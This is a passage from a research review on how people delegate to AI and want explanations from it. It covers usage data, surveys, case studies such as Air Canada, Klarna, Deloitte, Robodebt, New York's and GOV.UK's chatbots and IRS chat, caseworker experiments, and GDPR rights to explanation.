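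A gap remained when both products used the same model family, so Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability. However, people choose which product to use. Someone who wants to discuss every paragraph of an article will probably use chat, and someone who wants it finished quickly may prefer the agent. Only an experiment that assigned people to products could show how much the product changes their behaviour.

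### Who hands over more

Anthropic matched each work conversation to the job that normally includes the task. In conversations matched to the best-paid third of jobs, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn as in those matched to the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Users thus got more output from Claude on better-paid work without becoming less involved. The extra turns might reflect careful supervision or worse first answers.

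People in lower-income countries tend to use Claude in more automated ways, even after Anthropic adjusts for the tasks they bring. The June report also linked the records of about 9,700 users to a survey. The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. This fits Cheng's finding that women ask for fewer verdicts, although the two studies measured different things and women made up only 12% of Anthropic's sample.

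Experience with AI seems to make people more ambitious. Anthropic found in its March report that longer-term users of Claude attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often. The Decoder warns that this could widen existing inequalities, since early users would keep pulling ahead. But people who get poor results are more likely to give up, so long-term users would look more successful even if nobody had learned anything.

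Experience in a job may have the opposite effect. When asked what share of their tasks AI could do alone, people with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and knowledge of the context.

People who used Claude in the most automated way thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by delegating, or they may have delegated because they already believed it, as Biswas and colleagues' experiment would suggest. They also reported learning as much from AI as other users did. This is weak evidence against the fear that delegation erodes skills, because people can feel they are learning while losing the ability to do the work unaided.

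### More output than anyone can read

A person using a chatbot sees each answer, but someone running several agents at once may be unable to read everything they produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is the company's study of its own staff. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

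In a 40-hour week, that is 20 hours. An employee who can spare four hours for checking could read a fifth of the output. If she picks it at random, she will see about a fifth of the mistakes and may not recognise all of them. She can do better only if she knows where mistakes are likely, and most people in Fügener's photograph experiment failed at the same kind of sorting.

Wilmers and colleagues report that employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see, and by monitoring the process instead of reading each result. On Feng's scale, they are moving from approver towards observer. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge. Output per person also rose, with more code written, more sales closed and more contracts processed, which creates strong pressure to check less.

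Anthropic's employees aren't typical, because they know the technology unusually well and work for a company that sells it. The figures also measure only how long full checking would take, not how much checking people did or how many mistakes got through. But any organisation whose agents produce work faster than its staff can read it faces the same shortage of time. For example, a council that let agents draft all its decision letters could require officers to approve each one, yet leave them too little time to read the letters.

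### How often people ask why

None of Sharma's study, Cheng's study or the Economic Index measures how often people ask a chatbot why it gave a particular answer. The June report comes closest, with explanations as the most common output of Claude's chat and office products, at 17% of conversations. They made up 25% of personal conversations but only 9% of work ones. But this category covers explanations of any subject, so it doesn't separate users who ask how a mortgage works from users who ask why Claude advised them against taking one out.

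This is a serious gap, because laboratory rates of asking for explanations ranged from about 7% to 88% depending on the setting and cannot be applied to everyday chats. Existing methods could fill it. Researchers could have a model pick out conversations in which a chatbot made a recommendation, then count how many users questioned the reasons for it. They could also test whether users ask more when the chatbot contradicts a view they already stated, as accuracy motivation predicts and as Hüholt found for decisions about property.

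A low count of requests for explanations would be hard to interpret, because chatbots usually give reasons without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people who got an explanation with the answer had far fewer follow-up questions. Researchers would need to separate bare recommendations from those that came with reasons. They would also need to distinguish users who ask "why?" because they doubt the advice from those who want an argument to show someone else.

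## Surveys: what people say they would delegate and want explained

Surveys reach people who avoid AI as well as those who use it, and can cover decisions that somebody else makes with AI, such as whether to pay a benefit claim. Chat records cover only chatbot users and the tasks they bring to the chatbot. The weakness of surveys is that respondents don't have to act on their answers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that most studies of people consulting generative AI about health, law or money measure intentions or self-reported use, not observed reliance.

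### What people would give an agent and what they would keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life and work, ranging from finding a recipe to getting support in emotional distress. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

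People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%. The rest fell in between, and ratings varied widely by area.

| Area | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |

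Communication scored almost as high as travel. Work, physical health and creative tasks each averaged just under 2. In finance, about as many people wanted to hand over everything as wanted to hand over nothing.

Participants also rated how much they would trust different parties with each task. On a five-point scale, a team of a human worker and an AI agent averaged 3.43, about the same as a human alone (3.41) and considerably higher than an AI agent alone (3.02).

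Trust was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. Each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with a delegation rating 0.47 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Once Wheeler and colleagues took these factors into account, privacy concerns and general attitudes to AI made no clear difference. But participants rated trust and delegation for the same scenario in one sitting, so both answers may partly reflect a single feeling about the task.

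Some people wanted to keep activities because they valued doing them. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowered desired delegation by about 0.3 points, whereas moving the same distance on the trust scale changed it by about 1.9. Valuing an activity is different from wanting to make the decisions in it. Someone who loves cooking, for example, may still let an AI pick the recipe.

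People who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task also described how it should work. About two-thirds of the 2,156 usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and about a quarter asked for both. One person wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. The evidence that people want the final say is weak, because only 8.8% of answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding the AI.

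3.3% asked for sources, reasons or proof that the AI had done what it was told. The question did not mention explanations, so this figure shows how rarely people thought of them when they imagined delegating their own tasks.

The sample was unusually keen on AI. About 62% had a positive attitude to it and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so the wider public would probably delegate less.

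### When an institution uses the AI

People are much more cautious about AI that makes decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement. More people would let AI assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole decisions.

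British attitudes also depend on what the AI is used for. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. It found that 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. Yet people saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI that detects cancer, recognises faces for the police or assesses whether someone will repay a loan. They did not see more benefit than concern in AI that assesses welfare claims, and the share concerned about it had risen from 44% to 59% in two years.

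| Use of AI | Worried about overreliance on technology | Worried about transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 64% | 41% |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 60% | 54% |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | 57% | 54% |

For welfare claims, 60% also worried that AI would fail to account for differences between individuals. This happens to the council's applicant, whose account holds her mother's money. But only 18% of people had heard of AI being used for welfare claims, compared with 90% for facial recognition in policing, so most were reacting to a short description. Their views could change once they or their neighbours have dealt with such a system.

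In health care, most people want a human involved even if the AI is better. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% chose both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. It could also be ordinary caution, since a more accurate AI still makes mistakes that a doctor might catch. But that caution may be counterproductive, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person to an AI that outperforms people usually makes the results worse.

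In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 46% of 4,073 US adults said they had encountered a financial company's chatbot. Of these, 42% felt negative about the experience and 36% felt positive. Among people who had encountered AI in a fraud alert, 70% felt positive. A fraud alert protects customers' money without requiring anything difficult of them, whereas people who contact customer service usually have a problem to solve.

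### Explanations, appeals and being told

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The most common answer was laws and regulation (72%), followed by a way to appeal against AI decisions (65%) and information about how an AI had reached a decision about them (61%).

In a separate question, which noted that it may not always be possible to explain an AI's decision, 62% said an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% said accuracy was more important. These answers show what people value in principle, but not how much accuracy they would give up for explanations. Someone might accept one extra mistake in a thousand decisions, but not one in ten.

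The American surveys mostly asked whether people should be told that AI is involved. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. In New Jersey, 85% wanted companies to disclose whether customers are dealing with an AI or a human, according to ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025). Consumer Reports found that 82% wanted at least as many consumer protections when a financial company uses AI as when it does not.

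*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults. It found that 81% wanted to be told if AI helped make a diagnosis, 72% if it took notes during an appointment, and 56% if it scheduled one. Fewer people wanted disclosure when the stakes were lower.

Almost half of patients (46%) were unsure whether a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, while 16% said one had. Disclosure is a precondition for explanation, because patients cannot ask how AI helped with their diagnosis if they do not know that it did. Most people (63%) also wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

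### Who is more wary

What people want varies with age, though younger people are not uniformly more enthusiastic about AI. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about explanations and accuracy, people aged 55 and over most often answered that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Those aged 18 to 34 most often answered that an explanation should sometimes be given even if this reduces accuracy. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 26% of the youngest generation trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. But *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, from King's College London, reports that the youngest adults in Britain are more likely both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

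Trust in AI varies more with education than the desire to be told about its use does. Among Americans without a four-year degree, 32% hardly ever trusted information from AI, compared with 19% of those with a degree. According to Pew Research Center, 67% of people with a high school education or less consider it very or extremely important to be told about the use of AI in their health care, compared with 75% of college graduates.

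In Britain, 68% of people on lower incomes and 69% of those with few digital skills were uncomfortable with AI making decisions about them, compared with 63% overall. These differences are modest, but these groups may find it hardest to challenge a decision online. Views on police facial recognition differed more by ethnicity: it concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public.

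People who use AI frequently still have these worries. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users were also more confident but no better informed. Although 82% said they understood the basics, daily users correctly judged whether statements about AI were accurate only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The British and American researchers asked different questions, so the gaps between their figures do not show that one public is more cautious than the other.

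### What people want a chatbot to be like

People also have wishes about how a chatbot behaves. Hüholt and her co-authors studied these in three experiments with final samples of 113, 153 and 179 people. (Her thesis gives the total as 624, but these samples add up to 445, or 642 with a preliminary survey.) They compared "human-like" tasks, such as discussing a mental health problem, with "computer-like" ones, such as coding.

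In the first experiment, participants watched two versions of a chatbot and chose which they preferred. One version used greetings, emotional expressions and emoticons, and referred to itself as "I". In the second, participants were asked how much capacity to feel, and how much to think and plan, a helper would need for each task. In the third, students completed tasks with ChatGPT, and the researchers used software that counts types of words to analyse ChatGPT's replies in conversations containing 5,394 user prompts.

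| Measure | Human-like tasks | Computer-like tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the more human-like chatbot | 63% | 30% |
| Wanted capacity to feel (1 to 7) | 4.14 | 3.36 |
| Wanted capacity to think and plan (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.14 |
| Emotional language used by ChatGPT (score) | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| Analytical language used by ChatGPT (score) | 70.4 | 89.2 |

People wanted AI to be more able to feel for human-like tasks than for other tasks, but equally able to think for both. ChatGPT's language was more emotional in human-like tasks, but also less analytical. The extra emotional words had no detectable effect on how much feeling students saw in the chatbot, but the less analytical language made it seem less able to think. Students also trusted ChatGPT slightly less with human-like tasks, though the gap was smaller if they saw it as able to think and feel.

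The averages for wanted feeling overstate how much warmth people wanted from a chatbot, because they include participants who imagined a human helper. Across both kinds of task, people wanted a feeling score of 4.68 from a human but only 2.76 from a chatbot, well below the middle of the scale. The evidence that ChatGPT missed people's preferences is indirect. Different people took part in the second and third experiments, and analytical wording is only a rough sign of an ability to think and plan. The students used GPT-3.5, an old model, in a classroom exercise that required at least six prompts per task, and newer chatbots may adjust their manner differently.

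Users don't necessarily benefit when an AI system's manner makes them trust it more. If the council's chatbot sounded more thoughtful without becoming more accurate, applicants might follow its wrong advice more often.

### When stated wishes meet behaviour

People increasingly use AI that they say they distrust. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share who trusted its information at least most of the time stayed at around a fifth. In health care, too, use coexists with doubt. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that 42% were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four US adults had used AI for health information or advice.

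These answers need not conflict. A patient chooses when to open a chatbot and can ignore what it tells her, but she has little control over the software her doctor uses. It can also be sensible to consult a source one distrusts and check its answers. But Shaw and Nave's participants adopted most of the wrong answers they saw, so high distrust in a survey does not show that people check.

People may also object less to automated decisions after experiencing one. Consumer Reports found that only 20% of people would be comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages, but among people who had been through an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% felt negative. These figures are only loosely comparable, because a mortgage matters more than most credit decisions and people who got the loan had a reason to be pleased.

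Asking people how much they would pay is only a slightly stricter test when they don't actually have to pay. Wheeler and colleagues found that the median offer for automating a task was $5 a month, and about 30% of offers were zero. One person offered a one-time payment of $200,000.

The gap between how many people say they want explanations and how many look at them depends on the effort and risk involved in looking. More than 80% of Hüholt's participants opened an explanation that was free and new to them, a larger share than the 62% of Britons who think one should always be given. Only 45% looked at the explanation in Chan's loan experiment, where doing so took effort and could threaten a bonus.

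### Why people want explanations they seldom read

Survey respondents mostly answer as citizens, or as people whom a decision might affect, so they have reason to want explanations they will probably never read. Suppose a council decides 1,000 claims and wrongly refuses 20, and only those 20 applicants read the reasons. The other 980 explanations go unread, but all 1,000 applicants had good reason to want one available, because nobody knew in advance who would be wrongly refused. They may also expect the council to take more care if it has to justify its decisions.

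The officer's position is different because he has a queue to clear and the applicant bears most of the harm from a missed mistake. He could sincerely tell a pollster that every decision needs an explanation, then leave most of the explanations unopened at work. The insurance argument does not justify this, because an explanation that only he can see protects nobody unless he reads it.

Hüholt thinks people may read explanations less once explanations become routine. She also suggests that people may be more willing to read them when a decision affects them personally than when the consequences fall mainly on others. Researchers could test this by having the same people act first as applicants and later as officers with a queue, each time asking what they want explained and then recording which explanations they open.

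## Cases from companies and public services

Court rulings, audits and newspaper investigations show what organisations do when their AI makes a mistake that someone has to correct. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people don't sue an airline when its chatbot answers correctly, and newspapers rarely report that a city's chatbot passed a test. Cases are more useful for tracing who made a decision, who could ask for reasons, who checked it and who was held responsible for the result.

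### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website the same day for a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot replied that bereaved relatives could get a reduced fare, and that people who had already travelled could claim it within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt flew to Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel.

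In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot's information was accurate. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

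Moffatt decided to fly, relying on the chatbot, and employees decided to refuse the refund. The employees could explain the policy, but Moffatt never learned why the chatbot had got it wrong. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model. Moffatt, who was grieving, had in effect found the error for the airline. After almost three months, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were "misleading" and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it.

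Moffatt waited at least 15 months after the flight for the money. Many people would give up sooner over a few hundred dollars, so the small number of such rulings is weak evidence of how many customers chatbots mislead. The ruling also does not settle whether a contract could protect a company. Air Canada relied on its terms and conditions but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones.

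### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that Klarna compared this to the work of 700 people and hoped to shrink its workforce from 5,000 to 2,000.

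In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered (Fortune, 2025). Klarna started a trial in which students, professionals and entrepreneurs answered customers remotely. Siemiatkowski also promised that customers would always be able to reach a human if they wanted to.

The chatbot was still handling two-thirds of enquiries after this apparent reversal. Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would replace workers at outsourcing firms, and ITPro reports him saying that the change did not necessarily mean rehiring people en masse. By early 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The main change for customers was therefore the promise that they could reach a person instead of the chatbot.

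The size of the drop in quality is hard to judge because the evidence comes from Klarna itself. CX Dive quotes a 25% drop in repeat issues since the chatbot's launch, which is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's admission. But repeat issues can also drop because customers give up. To show whether customers gave up or had their problems solved, Klarna would have to publish how many asked for a person, how many got one, and how often that person changed the chatbot's answer.

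Klarna's executives chose to hand the work to AI, set the standard for it and judged the results. No tribunal or auditor was involved. A dissatisfied customer's main remedy was to go elsewhere, which people who need a benefit or have to pay a tax can't do.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

An organisation can also use AI without its client noticing. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, found widespread problems with the system. It also cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

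References let readers check what a report's claims are based on, much as an explanation does for an AI's answer. But an invented reference looks real until somebody looks it up. Emails released by the department, DEWR, show that a welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist. The journalist's enquiry led the department to demand an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day. Until then, neither Deloitte, which wrote the report, nor the department, which paid for it, had caught the errors.

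In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility and admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The letter does not mention AI or explain which checks staff had skipped and why. According to CFO Dive, the firm refunded just over A$97,000, or roughly 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000.

Responsibility was clear because a contract named the firm that owed the work, but the checking was weak. A client who receives a polished report from a well-known firm has little reason to look up every footnote, and the firm's reviewers may have assumed that whoever wrote the footnotes had read the papers. The false references gave the department a reason to doubt Deloitte's findings about the penalty system, even though they do not prove those findings wrong and the findings might have helped jobseekers.

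### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Automated welfare decisions had already gone wrong in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with an average from their yearly tax records. A student might have claimed benefits for the first half of a year, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have been earning while she claimed.

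The government then told people like her that they might owe money and left them to prove otherwise, often with years-old payslips. Many could not find out how officials had calculated the debt. The government eventually conceded that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over a minor mistake on a form. A computer model selected some applications for checking and treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed these applications without seeing why the model had selected them. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

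Neither system used a chatbot, and the victims needed faithful explanations rather than fluent ones. A single sentence, such as "we divided your yearly income by 26", would have shown the student what was wrong with her debt. People reviewed the Dutch model's selections, but an official who doesn't know why a file was flagged cannot tell whether the suspicion is reasonable. In both countries, the people with the strongest reason to find the mistake had the least information about it, and those in charge answered for it only years later.

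### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners follow the rules. When journalists tested it in 2024, its answers suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Anyone who followed this advice would have broken the law. The journalists asked the questions themselves, so their tests don't show how many business owners received such answers or acted on them.

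Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had known about the risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes him as saying of Air Canada's mistake, "That can't happen to government." After the journalists' first report, the city kept the chatbot running and put a more prominent warning on its page. It now told users to check every answer and not to treat any as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). This left the checking to shopkeepers, who had presumably used the chatbot because they didn't know the rules.

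The city's auditors examined the chatbot two years later for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When they asked how businesses should dispose of rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but could when the auditors put the words in a more usual order. The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

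The agency that ran the chatbot and the auditors disagreed about how well it worked, although they were using the same records.

| Measure | The agency's figure | The auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | about 2.25% of all responses | 71% of users who gave a rating |
| Accurate answers | over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% (August 2025) |

Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 were about 2.3% of the questions, which is the agency's figure, and 71% of the ratings, which is the auditors' figure. Neither percentage measures how many users were dissatisfied. The agency's is based on counting everyone who gave no rating as content, and the auditors' covers only people who gave one, who may have been unusually annoyed.

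The accuracy figures differ because the agency based its rate on the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. It also left out answers it had classed as having "room for improvement". A manager who saw only the first column would have had little reason to intervene.

The city closed the chatbot because of press coverage and a budget shortfall. An adviser to the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had read the coverage and suggested that closing the chatbot could save money. In January 2026, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Users had been giving it bad ratings, and the agency had listed inconsistent and inaccurate answers in its own reports as problems to fix, but officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot beyond its test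 phase.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government tested its chatbot for longer before releasing it. GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions, and it links to the pages it used. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of users found a 2023 prototype useful, but that its accuracy and safety needed to improve. The government then ran two public pilots.

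| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the web | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app | 641 | 2,670 |
| First weeks in the app, from 26 March 2026 | over 7,800 | over 15,000 |

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, then out of 100 questions within its scope, it would answer about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leave 12 unanswered.

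This accuracy figure falls within the range that New York's auditors calculated for a chatbot the mayor considered unusable, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they rest on different marking rules. The Government Digital Service counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, so many of the answers it marked inaccurate were correct but incomplete. New York's agency left the chatbot's weaker answers out of the calculation.

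There is less evidence about what users thought. In a survey of people who tried the chatbot in the app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from 45 responses. If so, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be between about 60% and 85%. The Government Digital Service also measured trust but gave no figure in its summary of the pilots.

The official launch, described in Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), came in May. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot. Users had to opt in and the government had not yet advertised it, so this low share isn't evidence of reluctance. Tests on the main website were due to start later in 2026. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing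 GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot "experimental".

GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions about anyone and does not try to give advice. Users decide what to do, and they can follow the links to check an answer at its source. Experts and automated tools also check samples of answers. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, but the chatbot cannot pass users on to staff. Two people used the comments under the launch announcement to ask for help with their own cases, one with a citizenship application and the other with an electronic visa. The Government Digital Service plans to add a handover to staff eventually.

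### Counting who gets through to a person

Transferring people from a chatbot to staff only helps if someone answers. At the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), taxpayers who owe money or have not filed a return can use a chatbot that gives prewritten replies and doesn't use generative AI. At the end of a session, they can ask for a live chat with an employee. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, reports how often people who tried to reach staff got help.

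| Outcome of live chats, February 2023 to December 2024 | Chats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employee dealt with the question or referred it to another department | 290,181 | 46% |
| Taxpayer left before reaching an employee | 136,838 | 22% |
| Either side left, or the connection failed | 127,288 | 20% |
| Employee told the taxpayer to phone instead | 81,377 | 13% |

The IRS does not count people who left before reaching an employee. Excluding them raises the share of resolved chats from 46% to 58%. Their number tripled from 2023 to 2024, so the IRS was leaving out the fastest-growing part of the problem.

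Even these counts are rough. The records contained 22,628 more outcomes than chats, and one report showed an employee handling 603 chats at the same time. The audit also does not give the total number of chatbot sessions, so readers cannot work out what share of users asked for a person.

The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked. Officials credited the automated chatbot with reducing phone calls, but TIGTA found that they had no analysis to support this. When the auditors typed 53 common terms into the chatbot, it failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of them. After each session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but officials told the auditors that nobody collected or reviewed the answers.

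Employees can also give poor service. In a separate review of two IRS phone lines, the same inspector general's staff listened to 200 calls and judged that 52 callers (26%) had received poor service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. A fair audit of a chatbot would include asking employees the same questions and comparing the answers.

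The chatbots audited in New York and at the IRS deal directly with the public, so the audits do not measure how often officials overrule an AI. Most of the evidence on AI that advises officials comes from researchers.

### How officials and caseworkers use AI advice

The Dutch scandal raised the question of whether officials accept an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. To test this, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of their performance. Participants did not follow the prediction blindly when other evidence contradicted it. But in one experiment with members of the public, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no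 significant difference.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this bias, so their study only weakly supports the common claim that officials use algorithms selectively to confirm stereotypes. The study took place shortly after the benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the publicity had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade, but a single experiment cannot show whether it will.

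In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation had no effect on their trust. Officers who rely on their own judgement in this way can catch some of the system's errors, but they will seldom use the system to correct their own.

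Experiments with caseworkers have measured both kinds of mistake. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities that help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. Most also saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance.

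| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% accurate | 57% |
| 80–93% accurate | 73% |
| 96–100% accurate | 76% |

Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96% if they had accepted every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and still only 65% with a chatbot that was always right. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau".

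The same caseworkers also followed bad advice. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. These results suggest that caseworkers had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, which is a different problem from trusting chatbots too much or too little in general. Urging staff to be more sceptical could lead them to follow fewer bad suggestions but also to reject more good ones.

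Caseworkers in the experiment could not look anything up, although they could at work. A real chatbot for the same job, built by the company Nava, also had a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline over time and concludes that staff need continuing support from their organisation. A chatbot that improves answers by 27 percentage points in a test does not help clients if caseworkers stop using it. But use could also have fallen because caseworkers had learned the rules they used to ask about, or had worked out which questions the chatbot was good for.

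*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, whose staff write notes on each family and set goals for it. Language models could follow broad themes through a family's notes, but they could not reliably identify the notes relevant to its goals. They did worse on complex cases, where identifying those notes takes a social worker's judgement. A caseworker who reads only the notes a model has selected may agree with everything in them and still miss the one that should have changed her decision. Her agency would not find this mistake by counting how often she overruled the model, because the model gave her no suggestion to reject.

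## Legal rights to an explanation and duties of human oversight

The council's applicant will probably never see the system that recommended refusing her. Whether she can find out what it did depends on where she lives and, under several laws, on how much the officer did before he signed the letter.

### Decisions made by machine alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises. People who consented or signed a contract can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets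 out.

Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. That phrase appears only in the regulation's introductory text, which is not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right to an explanation existed. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the dispute and also points out that Article 22 may fail to cover decisions that are largely but not solely automated.

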